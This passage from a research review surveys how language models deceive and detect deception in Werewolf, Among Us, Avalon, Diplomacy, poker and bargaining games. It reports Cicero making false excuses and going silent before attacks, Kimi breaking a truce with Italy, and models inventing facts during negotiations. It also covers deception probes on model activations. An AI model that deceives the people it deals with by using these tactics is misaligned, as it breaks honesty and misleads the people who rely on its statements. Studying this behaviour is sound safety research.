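More encouragingly, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the games, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. This result doesn't depend on the labels. The players learned something from longer interaction, but usually not enough for the villagers to win. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

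### Comparison with skilled human players

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who play Werewolf well, using more than 80 games from the television show Panda Kill. A model received the public information available at a decisive moment and chose among nine descriptions of what to do or conclude. The correct answer matched the choice of the winning side's best player.

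Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.0%, DeepSeek-R1 61.4% and GPT-5 60.3%, compared with 11% for guessing. Eight of the fifteen models scored below 50%. Models were better at picking persuasive statements than at reasoning about deception. GPT-5, for example, scored 79.5% on picking persuasive statements and 52.5% on reasoning about deception. In a separate task, GPT-5 was the best at identifying which players were on the other side, with 61.6%.

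Gemini's lead calls for some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and answer options. The episodes are on YouTube, and other human games are available as text, so models may have learned common strategies, or even particular games, from their training data. The winner's choice also may not have been the best one available. Since the models never played, the test resembles the story questions used for literal theory of mind more than a live game.

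When Song and colleagues replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 7% higher on voting and identifying opponents, which suggests that rhetoric can mislead models. GPT-5 gained only 1.3%, so stronger models may be less susceptible.

### Do models lie better than they detect lies?

Many papers on these games repeat the claim that models lie better than they detect lies, and Agarwal and colleagues adopt as their guiding hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection. The two skills are hard to compare because every successful lie is also a failed detection. If impostors win 70% of games between copies of one model, the model may be good at lying or bad at detecting lies, or the rules may favour impostors. Having people play the same game would provide a baseline, but most of these studies lack one.

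Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found in 2025 that deception improves more than detection from weaker to stronger models. Mirakhor's newer results suggest the opposite. Among open models, larger ones detected impostors better but did not deceive better. Among commercial models, the most capable ones tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) detected impostors better than cheaper models from the same families but deceived about equally well. In games between copies of the same model, every model's deception score was below zero, so the discussions don't seem to have helped impostors hide.

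AmongUs-X may understate how good the best liars are, though. Unaided impostors often confessed to the killing or mentioned where it happened, so after each kill the game now gives the impostor an alibi and three possible lies to choose from. The impostor no longer has to do much of what Red did in the example, which gives a stronger model less opportunity to show that it can do it better. The game also alerts listeners to some contradictions between what a player says and what they have seen, which makes lies easier to detect.

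In the same games, impostors generally did worse against a different model than against copies of themselves. A model's lies may work best on listeners that reason as it does. If so, success against copies is weak evidence that a model can work out what an unfamiliar partner will believe.

Researchers have so far tested the newest models mainly as detectors. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the models the discussions, votes and mission results from 25 games of Avalon and asked which two of the four players were evil. Random guessing would identify both evil players in about four of the games.

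| Model | Games in which it named exactly the two evil players |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

Models with these scores are far from helpless against lies. But other models wrote the dialogue, using tactics such as half-truths or reverse accusations that Saad and colleagues' procedure assigned to each speaker. Such lies may be easier to recognise than those of a player trying to win. The test also can't show whether the same models lie better than they detect lies. The old claim that they do therefore has some support for the models of early 2025 but no convincing support for the newest.

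Researchers can also look for deception inside the model instead of in its words. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the open model Phi-4. One, trained on an existing dataset of contrasting honest and dishonest examples, scored 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying in Among Us, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The suspicions of the Werewolf players in Agarwal and colleagues' study scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the same kind of scale. This gap overstates the classifier's advantage, because the labels came from different sources and the deception label in Among Us nearly matched the impostor role. The classifier may have detected that the model had a deceptive role, whatever it was saying at the time.

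### How models word their lies

Milkowski and Weninger sorted the deceptive statements in their 1,100 games and found few outright lies. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements. A typical example is a player saying they were near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened. Another 2.2% were false, 0.7% concealed something, and the rest couldn't be classified. None of the types predicted whether the impostors won.

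Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods and leaves vagueness as the easy alternative. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o could mislead people with mostly accurate claims. But Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly made false claims in the same experiments, and Llama 3.2 is a single, older model. The set-up also affects how models deceive. In AmongUs-X, a filter that rejects self-incriminating or impossible statements raised the share of impostors' statements containing a false alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%.

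The category labels also came from a model, Gemini, which agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. Concealment is especially hard to count this way because what a player leaves out isn't in the transcript. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. This pattern may partly arise because such games have more meetings and therefore more talk.

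Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs that a player was a werewolf in 150 Chinese-language games between 12 models. In earlier comparisons of the two sides, differences in role could look like signs of lying. A seer reports inspections and a werewolf doesn't, so their speeches differ even if both tell the truth. Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers.

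The werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. The difference in certainty was about one extra word in every 1,350, which no listener would notice in speeches of at most 240 characters. The werewolves' apparently greater use of emotional language came almost entirely from the word *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence", and the difference disappeared when that word was excluded.

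Human raters who didn't know the roles found clearer signs in 392 statements. Werewolves over-explained more in their own defence, presented themselves more as reliable and fair, and talked more about themselves. Five models judging single statements correctly identified the speaker's side 60.8 to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These are signs of a role and not necessarily of a lie, because Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true. Werewolves also know who their teammates are, which could change how they talk even when they are honest. The problem shows up in one of the paper's own checks, where a simple text classifier distinguished the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy but was just as good at distinguishing ordinary villagers from seers and other special roles on the villagers' side (89.8%).

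In another experiment, Cui and colleagues had six models write speeches for the same moments in a game, either as an ordinary villager or as a werewolf instructed to speak like a villager. The models used about one more word expressing certainty per 600 words when writing as werewolves. They seem to have been imitating a somewhat overconfident villager. This shows that a secret role can affect a model's word choice, although the instruction to imitate a villager may have caused the difference.

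### Games with people and public tournaments

In most of these experiments, models deceive other models. One exception is a Werewolf system built on GPT-4, which, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, won as many games in the werewolf role as people did. A separate policy trained on rewards helped choose its moves, so the result can't be credited to the language model alone. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) objects that the players had to take turns, which may favour models and isn't how people normally talk in such a game.

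*CaM-Wolf* (2026) tested a newer system with 16 volunteers, who each played five games with four AI players. The system won more often than the other AI players and received the fewest votes, including from the volunteers. Receiving few votes doesn't show that it lies well, since honest villagers also want to avoid votes. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) likewise places one person among several models. With only one person in each game, a model can often survive by convincing the other models. A game with one model and several people would better test whether the model can deceive people.

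There is also some evidence that language models can detect human liars. *Hidden in Plain Text* cites an earlier experiment in which a language model read transcripts of human Mafia games and identified the mafia more often than chance. After Saad and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on their artificial Avalon games, it solved 18 of the 25 test games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between people, the trained model named exactly the evil players only 35% of the time, while the untrained model did so 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the prompt. Training on lies that models had been instructed to write made Qwen's round-by-round suspicions more accurate, but did not reliably help it identify the evil players in human games.

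Public tournaments now make it easier to compare current models. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena, a platform where models compete in games (Kelly, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings at first, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The rankings are harder to tune for than a fixed set of questions because the opponents keep changing. But they measure success against other models, so a model could reach the top by exploiting habits that people don't share.

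## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

Unlike impostors in Among Us, players of Diplomacy can choose whether to lie. They need one another's help, and a player nobody trusts won't get any, so honesty is often the better strategy and a liar has to pick the right moment. This makes the game a good test of whether a model can judge what a particular partner will believe and do. But the results are hard to interpret, because a player who breaks a promise may not have been lying when they made it.

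### How the game works

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players control Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. The number of centres a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can keep, and anyone who captures 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, but no agreement is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once.

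All units are equally strong, so one army can't dislodge another by itself. It needs support from a nearby unit, which gives up its own move to help. That unit may belong to another player, and much of the negotiation is about this kind of support.

Suppose Germany has an army in Belgium. France has an army in neighboring Picardy and plans to move it back to guard the empty port of Brest. England has a fleet in the North Sea and offers to support a French attack on Belgium. Two units would beat one, so France agrees and orders the attack. But England moves its fleet into the English Channel, so the attack is one against one and fails. The French army is still in Picardy, and the English fleet is now next to undefended Brest.

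Promised support can fail to arrive for at least four reasons:

| Reason | Example | Evidence needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | England already planned to enter the Channel when it made the offer | England's plan at the time of the promise |
| Change of plan | England meant to help, then heard a rumour that France would attack London | England's plans before and after the rumour |
| Failed order | England wrote the support order incorrectly, or an enemy attack on the fleet cut the support | The order as written and its result |
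| Misread board | England's fleet was in the Norwegian Sea, which doesn't border Belgium | What England believed about the board |

England's promise to France is a lie only if England believes it is false when making it. If England changes its plan later, it can still deceive France by keeping quiet about the change so that France will act on the promise.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

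The best-known Diplomacy program is Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combined a language model, very small by today's standards, with a separate planning program. The researchers trained the language model on messages from about 40,000 online games between people. During each turn, Cicero went through five steps:

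1. It predicted what every player was likely to do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It searched for the orders that would work best for it given those predictions. To evaluate positions, it used what it had learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.
3. It formed an intent for the conversation, which combined its own planned orders with orders for the other player. These had to be orders that the other player might plausibly give, and Cicero picked the ones that were best for itself.
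4. The language model wrote several possible messages to fit the intent. If the intent had the partner supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, for example, a message might ask for that support.
5. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one.

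Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's planner worked directly from its predictions of other players' moves, so Cicero couldn't predict a partner's move and then fail to act on the prediction, as early language models often did. The planner needed only the probability that each player would give particular orders, although Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as inferring players' beliefs and intentions.

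### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make Cicero's messages match its plans by labelling each message in the training data with an intent, meaning the orders the message implied. They predicted these orders with a model trained only on situations where players seemed to be telling the truth. The orders that players actually gave would have been poor labels, since people sometimes lie or change their minds. Cicero thus learned to offer support when the intent included giving support. In play, the intent contained the orders that Cicero was really planning for the current turn.

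Meta's researchers called the result largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". They give several examples:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
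- Playing Austria, it attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to attack each other. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The attack on Russia may have been a change of plan. Cicero made up the girlfriend, but it may have been imitating the excuses people make. The North Sea case is the most convincing evidence of deception, because Cicero had agreed to the invasion before it reassured England. Park and colleagues argue that a later change of mind therefore can't explain the reassurance.

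Cicero's design suggests how it could break promises without a plan to deceive. In the intent that guided its messages, only the orders for the current turn came from the planner. Orders for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about those turns didn't have to match what Cicero would do.

In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes another way it misled people. Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, but it often stopped replying to players it was about to attack. Its language model would write honest messages about the attack, and the filter would reject them all because sending them would be a strategic mistake. If Cicero was still trying to work with the player afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from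 people, who make the same excuse when they haven't replied. Players often forgave it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

Cicero therefore deceived people in the sense used here, since it gained by concealing its plans and making false excuses. But this doesn't show that it worked out what its partners would believe. The filter only had to estimate that a message would hurt Cicero's position, and the excuse was a habit copied from human players.

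Players can deceive each other in Diplomacy without exchanging messages. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game that has no messages. Diplodocus first moved into one of his home centres, which usually signals war, but then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason. When he started cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked immediately.

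### Tactics more than persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero won by negotiating well. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

Players wrote down their planned orders before each round of talks. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and didn't order it:

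$$BC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}} \notin A_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{msg}}$ is the promised move and $A_{\text{final}}$ is the set of orders that the player finally gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
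| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and they broke more commitments. The figures for commitments are uncertain, because only about half of the messages that the automatic detector flagged contained a broken commitment. The figures also include more than lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues deliberately count unannounced changes of plan, because these also leave the listener with a false belief. The count covers only messages, so it misses the times when Cicero stayed silent.

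The human players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. Players also knew that bots were taking part and became fairly good at recognising them, so they may have distrusted Cicero because it was a machine. That distrust could also partly explain why it had difficulty persuading them.

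In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Some of the talking copies used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won mainly through tactics. The experiment didn't test how much Cicero's messages helped against people, but its games with people also suggest that persuasion wasn't its main strength.

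### Broken promises by general-purpose models

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a program that describes the board in text so that any language model can play. They measured how often four models kept their promises, with each model playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the tested model's messages, and another checked whether the model's next orders kept them.

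Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi K2 broke the most, 51.2%. These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised:

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
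| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models recognize how much each promise would restrict them and break the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model that left all its units in place would keep every promise to stay out of a conflict and break every promise to support another player. Smaller models often left most of their units in place. With the basic instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time.

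Supporting another player was especially difficult in this set-up. The program gave each model a list of possible orders, but the list left out support for other players' units, so the model had to work out those orders from the map. The game rejected about 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Even valid orders to support a move worked only about half the time, often because an enemy cut the support or the order had no effect.

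The promise measure can't separate most of these cases. It can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, because the second judge sees only the promise and the later orders. The judge must also classify each broken promise as strategic, opportunistic, chaotic or made under pressure, but can only guess from the same evidence. Its instructions count failure to act as breaking a promise, so a model that misread the board looks the same as one that lied. If a model keeps writing an invalid order, the program replaces it with an order to hold, which would probably count as a broken promise too. The measure may correctly recognise one kind of failure, in which the model orders the promised support and an enemy cuts it.

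The first judge may also find promises that nobody made, because it counts phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. The only reported check of its reliability compared GPT-4o with itself at different settings, so the results could agree and still be wrong.

The difference between Kimi and Gemini is better evidence of deliberate betrayal than the overall rates. The two models were almost equally bad at keeping promises to join attacks and fairly close on promises of support. Kimi's higher total comes mostly from breaking promises of restraint, such as promises not to attack a player, which is harder to do by accident. This difference doesn't show whether Kimi was lying when it made the promises.

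The models' private notes could help show whether a model that broke a promise had lied. After each round of talks, every model had to write down which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. If a model wrote that it would support France and its order then failed, it probably didn't lie. The published rates aren't based on these notes.

Duffy and colleagues quote Kimi's notes from one game. Playing France, Kimi threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, and Kimi invaded anyway three turns later. In the notes, Kimi describes the invasion as a way to disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion, so it was clearly deliberate. The notes don't show whether Kimi had already planned the invasion when it made the deal.

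In another game, Kimi played Turkey against OpenAI's o3 and behaved very differently. It gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, kept asking for cooperation while o3 took the rest of its territory, and finally offered o3 information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi adapts to the strength of its opponent, which would be a sign of functional theory of mind. But the change could also be due to Kimi playing a different country in a much weaker position, and these are only two games.

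### When negotiation makes a model play worse

Negotiation doesn't always help a model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, compared Diplomacy games with and without it. These are the results with four agents:

| Model | Supply centres without negotiation | Supply centres with negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
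| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

o1 also controlled only 18 regions at the end, down from 37. Yao and colleagues think that so much social interaction disrupted its planning. But o1's orders succeeded more often with negotiation than without it. Its moves worked 85% of the time instead of 70%, and its attacks 83% instead of 44%, which is hard to reconcile with a breakdown in planning.

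Perhaps o1 was too peaceful. Its messages favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, by far the highest ratio of the six models, and other players accepted 67% of its proposals, also the highest share. A model that is good at making agreements can still lose ground if they stop it from expanding. DeepSeek-R1, which was much more inclined to provoke conflict, lost no centres when negotiation was allowed. But the table gives no measure of uncertainty, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

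Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with o3, which stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. It beat Kimi by 3.1 points on their scoring scale without negotiation, but scored about the same as Kimi with it. The researchers suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a model label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, reassuring and apologising. All eight were associated with gaining supply centres, most strongly discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24) and building rapport (0.20). However, players who used more of these tactics also wrote much more, and the tactics may be partly a result of success, since a player who is doing well may have more allies to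 talk to.

Li and colleagues then had three small open models write replies at 1,000 points in human games. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, especially in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts. Training on messages by successful human players made the models more like people. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the training helped them win, and Cicero's record suggests that a program can win without negotiating like a person.

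### Newer models and other games

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published how often this year's leading models break promises in Diplomacy. Two studies of other games give some idea of how newer models behave.

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game in which each side sees only part of the map. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, played 54 matches. They made many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted each other, and they accepted only one peace offer. About 58% of the illegal actions came from mistakes about the state of the game or hidden parts of the map. Models should make fewer such mistakes in Diplomacy, where they can see the whole board, but the result shows why researchers need to rule out misreadings before calling a broken promise a betrayal.

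*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where a model could depart from a publicly announced action. A judge then rated the model's reasoning in 20,428 such departures on a five-point scale, which separates reasoning that doesn't mention the announcement, reasoning that describes a change of mind, and reasoning that uses words such as "lie" or "betray". This is more informative than comparing promises with actions alone. But the wording doesn't establish whether a model planned to lie or changed its mind, because it can call a change of mind a betrayal or describe a planned lie neutrally.

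### Asking what the proposer would gain

A player in Diplomacy has to decide whether to trust a promise before seeing any orders. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, developed a method for detecting offers that are too good to be true. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to do $\hat a_i$ and promises to do $\hat a_j$ in return. Let $a_i$ be what $i$ would otherwise have done, $a_j$ what $j$ might do instead of keeping the promise, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ the estimated values for the two players. The method calculates three quantities:

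$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j) \\
\text{Switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j) \\
\text{Edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what the listener gains by agreeing if the promise is honest. The switch is what the listener loses if the proposer breaks the promise. The edge is what a proposer who breaks the promise gains because the listener agreed.

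Suppose that, in the earlier example, France's position is worth 8 if it attacks Belgium with English support, 6 if it guards Brest while England does as promised, and 5 if it attacks Belgium but England enters the Channel. The bait is 8 − 6 = 2 and the switch is 8 − 5 = 3. If entering the Channel is worth 7 to England when France has attacked Belgium but only 5 when France has guarded Brest, the edge is 7 − 5 = 2. All three are positive, so France should be suspicious.

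Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a classifier on these values and the text of the messages. They tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies.

| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the three values | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |

Only 8% of the messages were lies. The classifier flagged about 20 messages and was wrong about one. Llama flagged almost half of all messages, and its flags were hardly more accurate than random guesses. It is a small model, though, and a current model might do much better. On a larger set of games that included Cicero, human reviewers agreed with about 73% of the classifier's warnings.

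The classifier missed 61 lies, and 41 of these contained no specific proposal to evaluate. For example, a player may falsely claim to be a loyal friend without asking for any particular move. The method also can't detect Cicero's tendency to go silent.

Its one false alarm in the first test was a message in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained by breaking the promise but kept it. The three values measure a player's incentive to deceive, but a player with a strong incentive may still be honest.

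## Bluffing and false claims in bargaining and card games

A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise gains only if a particular partner believed it. A poker player can bluff well without knowing anything about the opponent, because the size of the bet determines how often to bluff. But to take advantage of someone who folds too often by bluffing more, the player must know that opponent's habits. Few studies of language models in poker or bargaining have separated general bluffing skill from the ability to adapt to a particular opponent.

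### How often to bluff

Suppose that Ann and Ben are playing the last betting round of a poker hand. The pot holds $P$, and Ann bets $b$. Ben can fold, or he can call by paying $b$ himself. To keep things simple, assume that if Ben calls, Ann's strong hands always win and her bluffs always lose. If a share $q$ of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling earns Ben on average

$$q(P+b) - (1-q)\,b$$

because he wins the pot and Ann's bet when she is bluffing and loses $b$ when she isn't. Folding earns him nothing. The two choices are equally good for him when

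$$q = \frac{b}{P+2b}$$

For a bet the size of the pot, this is one third. For a bet half that size, it is one quarter.

If Ann bluffs at this rate, she wins the same amount on average whether Ben calls or folds. Suppose the pot and the bet are both $100. If Ben always folds, Ann wins $100 per bet. If he always calls, she wins $200 two thirds of the time and loses $100 one third of the time, which also averages $100. Ann needs to know only the pot $P$ and the bet $b$, so she can play this way against a stranger.

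But this strategy also earns her nothing extra if Ben plays badly. A bluff wins $P$ if Ben folds and loses $b$ if he calls, so it is profitable when he folds with a probability $f$ such that

$$fP - (1-f)\,b > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad f > \frac{b}{P+b}$$

A pot-sized bluff breaks even if Ben folds half the time. If he folds 70% of the time, each bluff earns Ann $40 on average, and she should bluff with every weak hand. If he folds 30% of the time, each bluff loses $40 on average, and she should never bluff. To choose correctly, Ann needs to know how often Ben folds but not why, so a tally of his folds is enough.

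### Language models at poker

Kelly presents Google's poker benchmark as a test of whether models can infer opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles. *Game Arena* (2026) reports how often ten models raised when they were first to act in two-player Texas Hold'em. Raising with a weak hand in this position is a kind of bluff, since the player hopes the opponent will fold. To show adaptation, researchers would have to check whether a model bluffs more against opponents who fold more, but the published statistics are averages over opponents.

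Grok 4 raised with 95.0% of its hands and was the third-biggest winner, gaining 27.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3% and had the worst result, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Their results must differ mostly because of what they did after raising, so the rate of early aggression is a poor measure of how well a model bluffs.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) suggests why language models have trouble bluffing at the fixed rate. Public discussions of poker explain single hands, and a model can learn from them to give a plausible reason for bluffing with a particular hand. But even if there is a good reason for each bluff, bluffs may not make up one third of all pot-sized bets.

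*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI models on a small two-player version of Liar's Poker, in which players make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all the hidden hands. o3 and GPT-4.1 calculated the odds of the unknown digits, bid the same way every time and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. All the language models tested did worse than Solly, a specialised program trained by reinforcement learning, but they improved when they received guidance from such a program.

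More recent models may be able to work out the fixed rate themselves. weyxie's blog post *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute* describes tests of three Claude models on toy games. All three did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 played at or near equilibrium, even as the games became more complicated, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 still did poorly. weyxie expects further progress on everything except perhaps modelling the opponent.

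A poker program that isn't a language model gives a clearer example of bluffing adapted to the opponent. The program, described in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It won significantly more against several kinds of flawed opponent and remained competitive against equilibrium play. It can therefore both bluff and adapt to its opponent, and it learned to adapt from records of play, without any description of what opponents think.

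### Reservation prices and outside options

In bargaining, the hidden information is usually how badly each side needs the deal. An *outside option* is what someone can do if the talks fail, such as buying from another shop. It determines their *reservation price*, the worst price they should accept. If a buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, both gain from any price in between. The $1 gap is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it, so each side has a reason to misrepresent its reservation price.

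In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. Although nobody had programmed them to do so, some agents feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it for something they wanted. This tactic works on any partner who takes a stated interest at face value, so an agent can learn it without knowing much about its partner.

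### Lying and bargaining skill

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with one another in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. In one, a homeowner haggles with a contractor over a single price. In another, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. In the third, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm, and the two disagree about whether regulators will approve it. Each side knows only its own preferences and outside option, and the two sides have six rounds to agree.

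To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues used the share of the surplus that each side obtained. They modelled the average share $\mu$ of model $i$ against model $j$ as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma x + \phi_s$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's bargaining skill, $x$ is 1 if model $i$ speaks first and −1 if it doesn't, and $\phi_s$ is the advantage of its role in scenario $s$. Without the last two terms, a model that often played the stronger role would look more skilled than it is. The researchers set the skill of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero. GPT-5's skill of 0.22 means it would get about 55.5% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash if neither had an advantage from its role or from speaking first.

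GPT-5 also counted lies, using each side's private instructions as the truth. It counted invented facts ("my boss said...") and false statements about the speaker's own limits or the rules, but not vague claims such as "budget is tight". The lie rate is the number of lies per message, given here per 100 messages.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Skill | Rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 0.22 | 1 |
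| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 0.13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | −0.01 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | −0.02 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | −0.27 | 11 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 | −0.36 | 13 |

How often a model lied had no obvious connection to how well it bargained. Gemini 3 Pro lied three and a half times as often as Grok 4 and bargained about equally well. Grok 3 Mini lied even less than Grok 4 but ranked tenth.

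In 3,270 negotiated deals over several issues, the side that lied more tended to get slightly more of the surplus. One extra lie per message was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the surplus, after adjusting for which models were bargaining. This doesn't show that the lies earned the extra share, because a model that bargains hard may both lie more and concede less. Another model rated each side's suitability for repeat business, and the side with the better rating tended to get less. The models never met again, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt them in later deals.

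Most models lied more when negotiating only over price than in deals over several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3 to 50.4 lies per 100 messages, and o4-mini's from 6.4 to 46.8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators haggling over a price rely on stories about costs or rival quotes that the other side can't check. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 47.9 to 24.0.

The exact rates of lying are uncertain because eight models that judged all the transcripts agreed only weakly on the number of lies. GPT-5's counts did correlate at 0.76 with the average of two human annotators' counts on 96 transcripts.

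In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues had copies of the same model negotiate a job offer while keeping private notes on the offers so far and on what the partner seemed to want. They measured the total surplus the copies created. The notes reliably helped only three of 12 models. Having the models also plan their tactics raised this to six, but the gains went mostly to weaker models. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 did no better with either method, perhaps because they may already keep track of the partner without notes. The notes also list every offer, so the gains may come as much from keeping track of the offers as from thinking about the partner.

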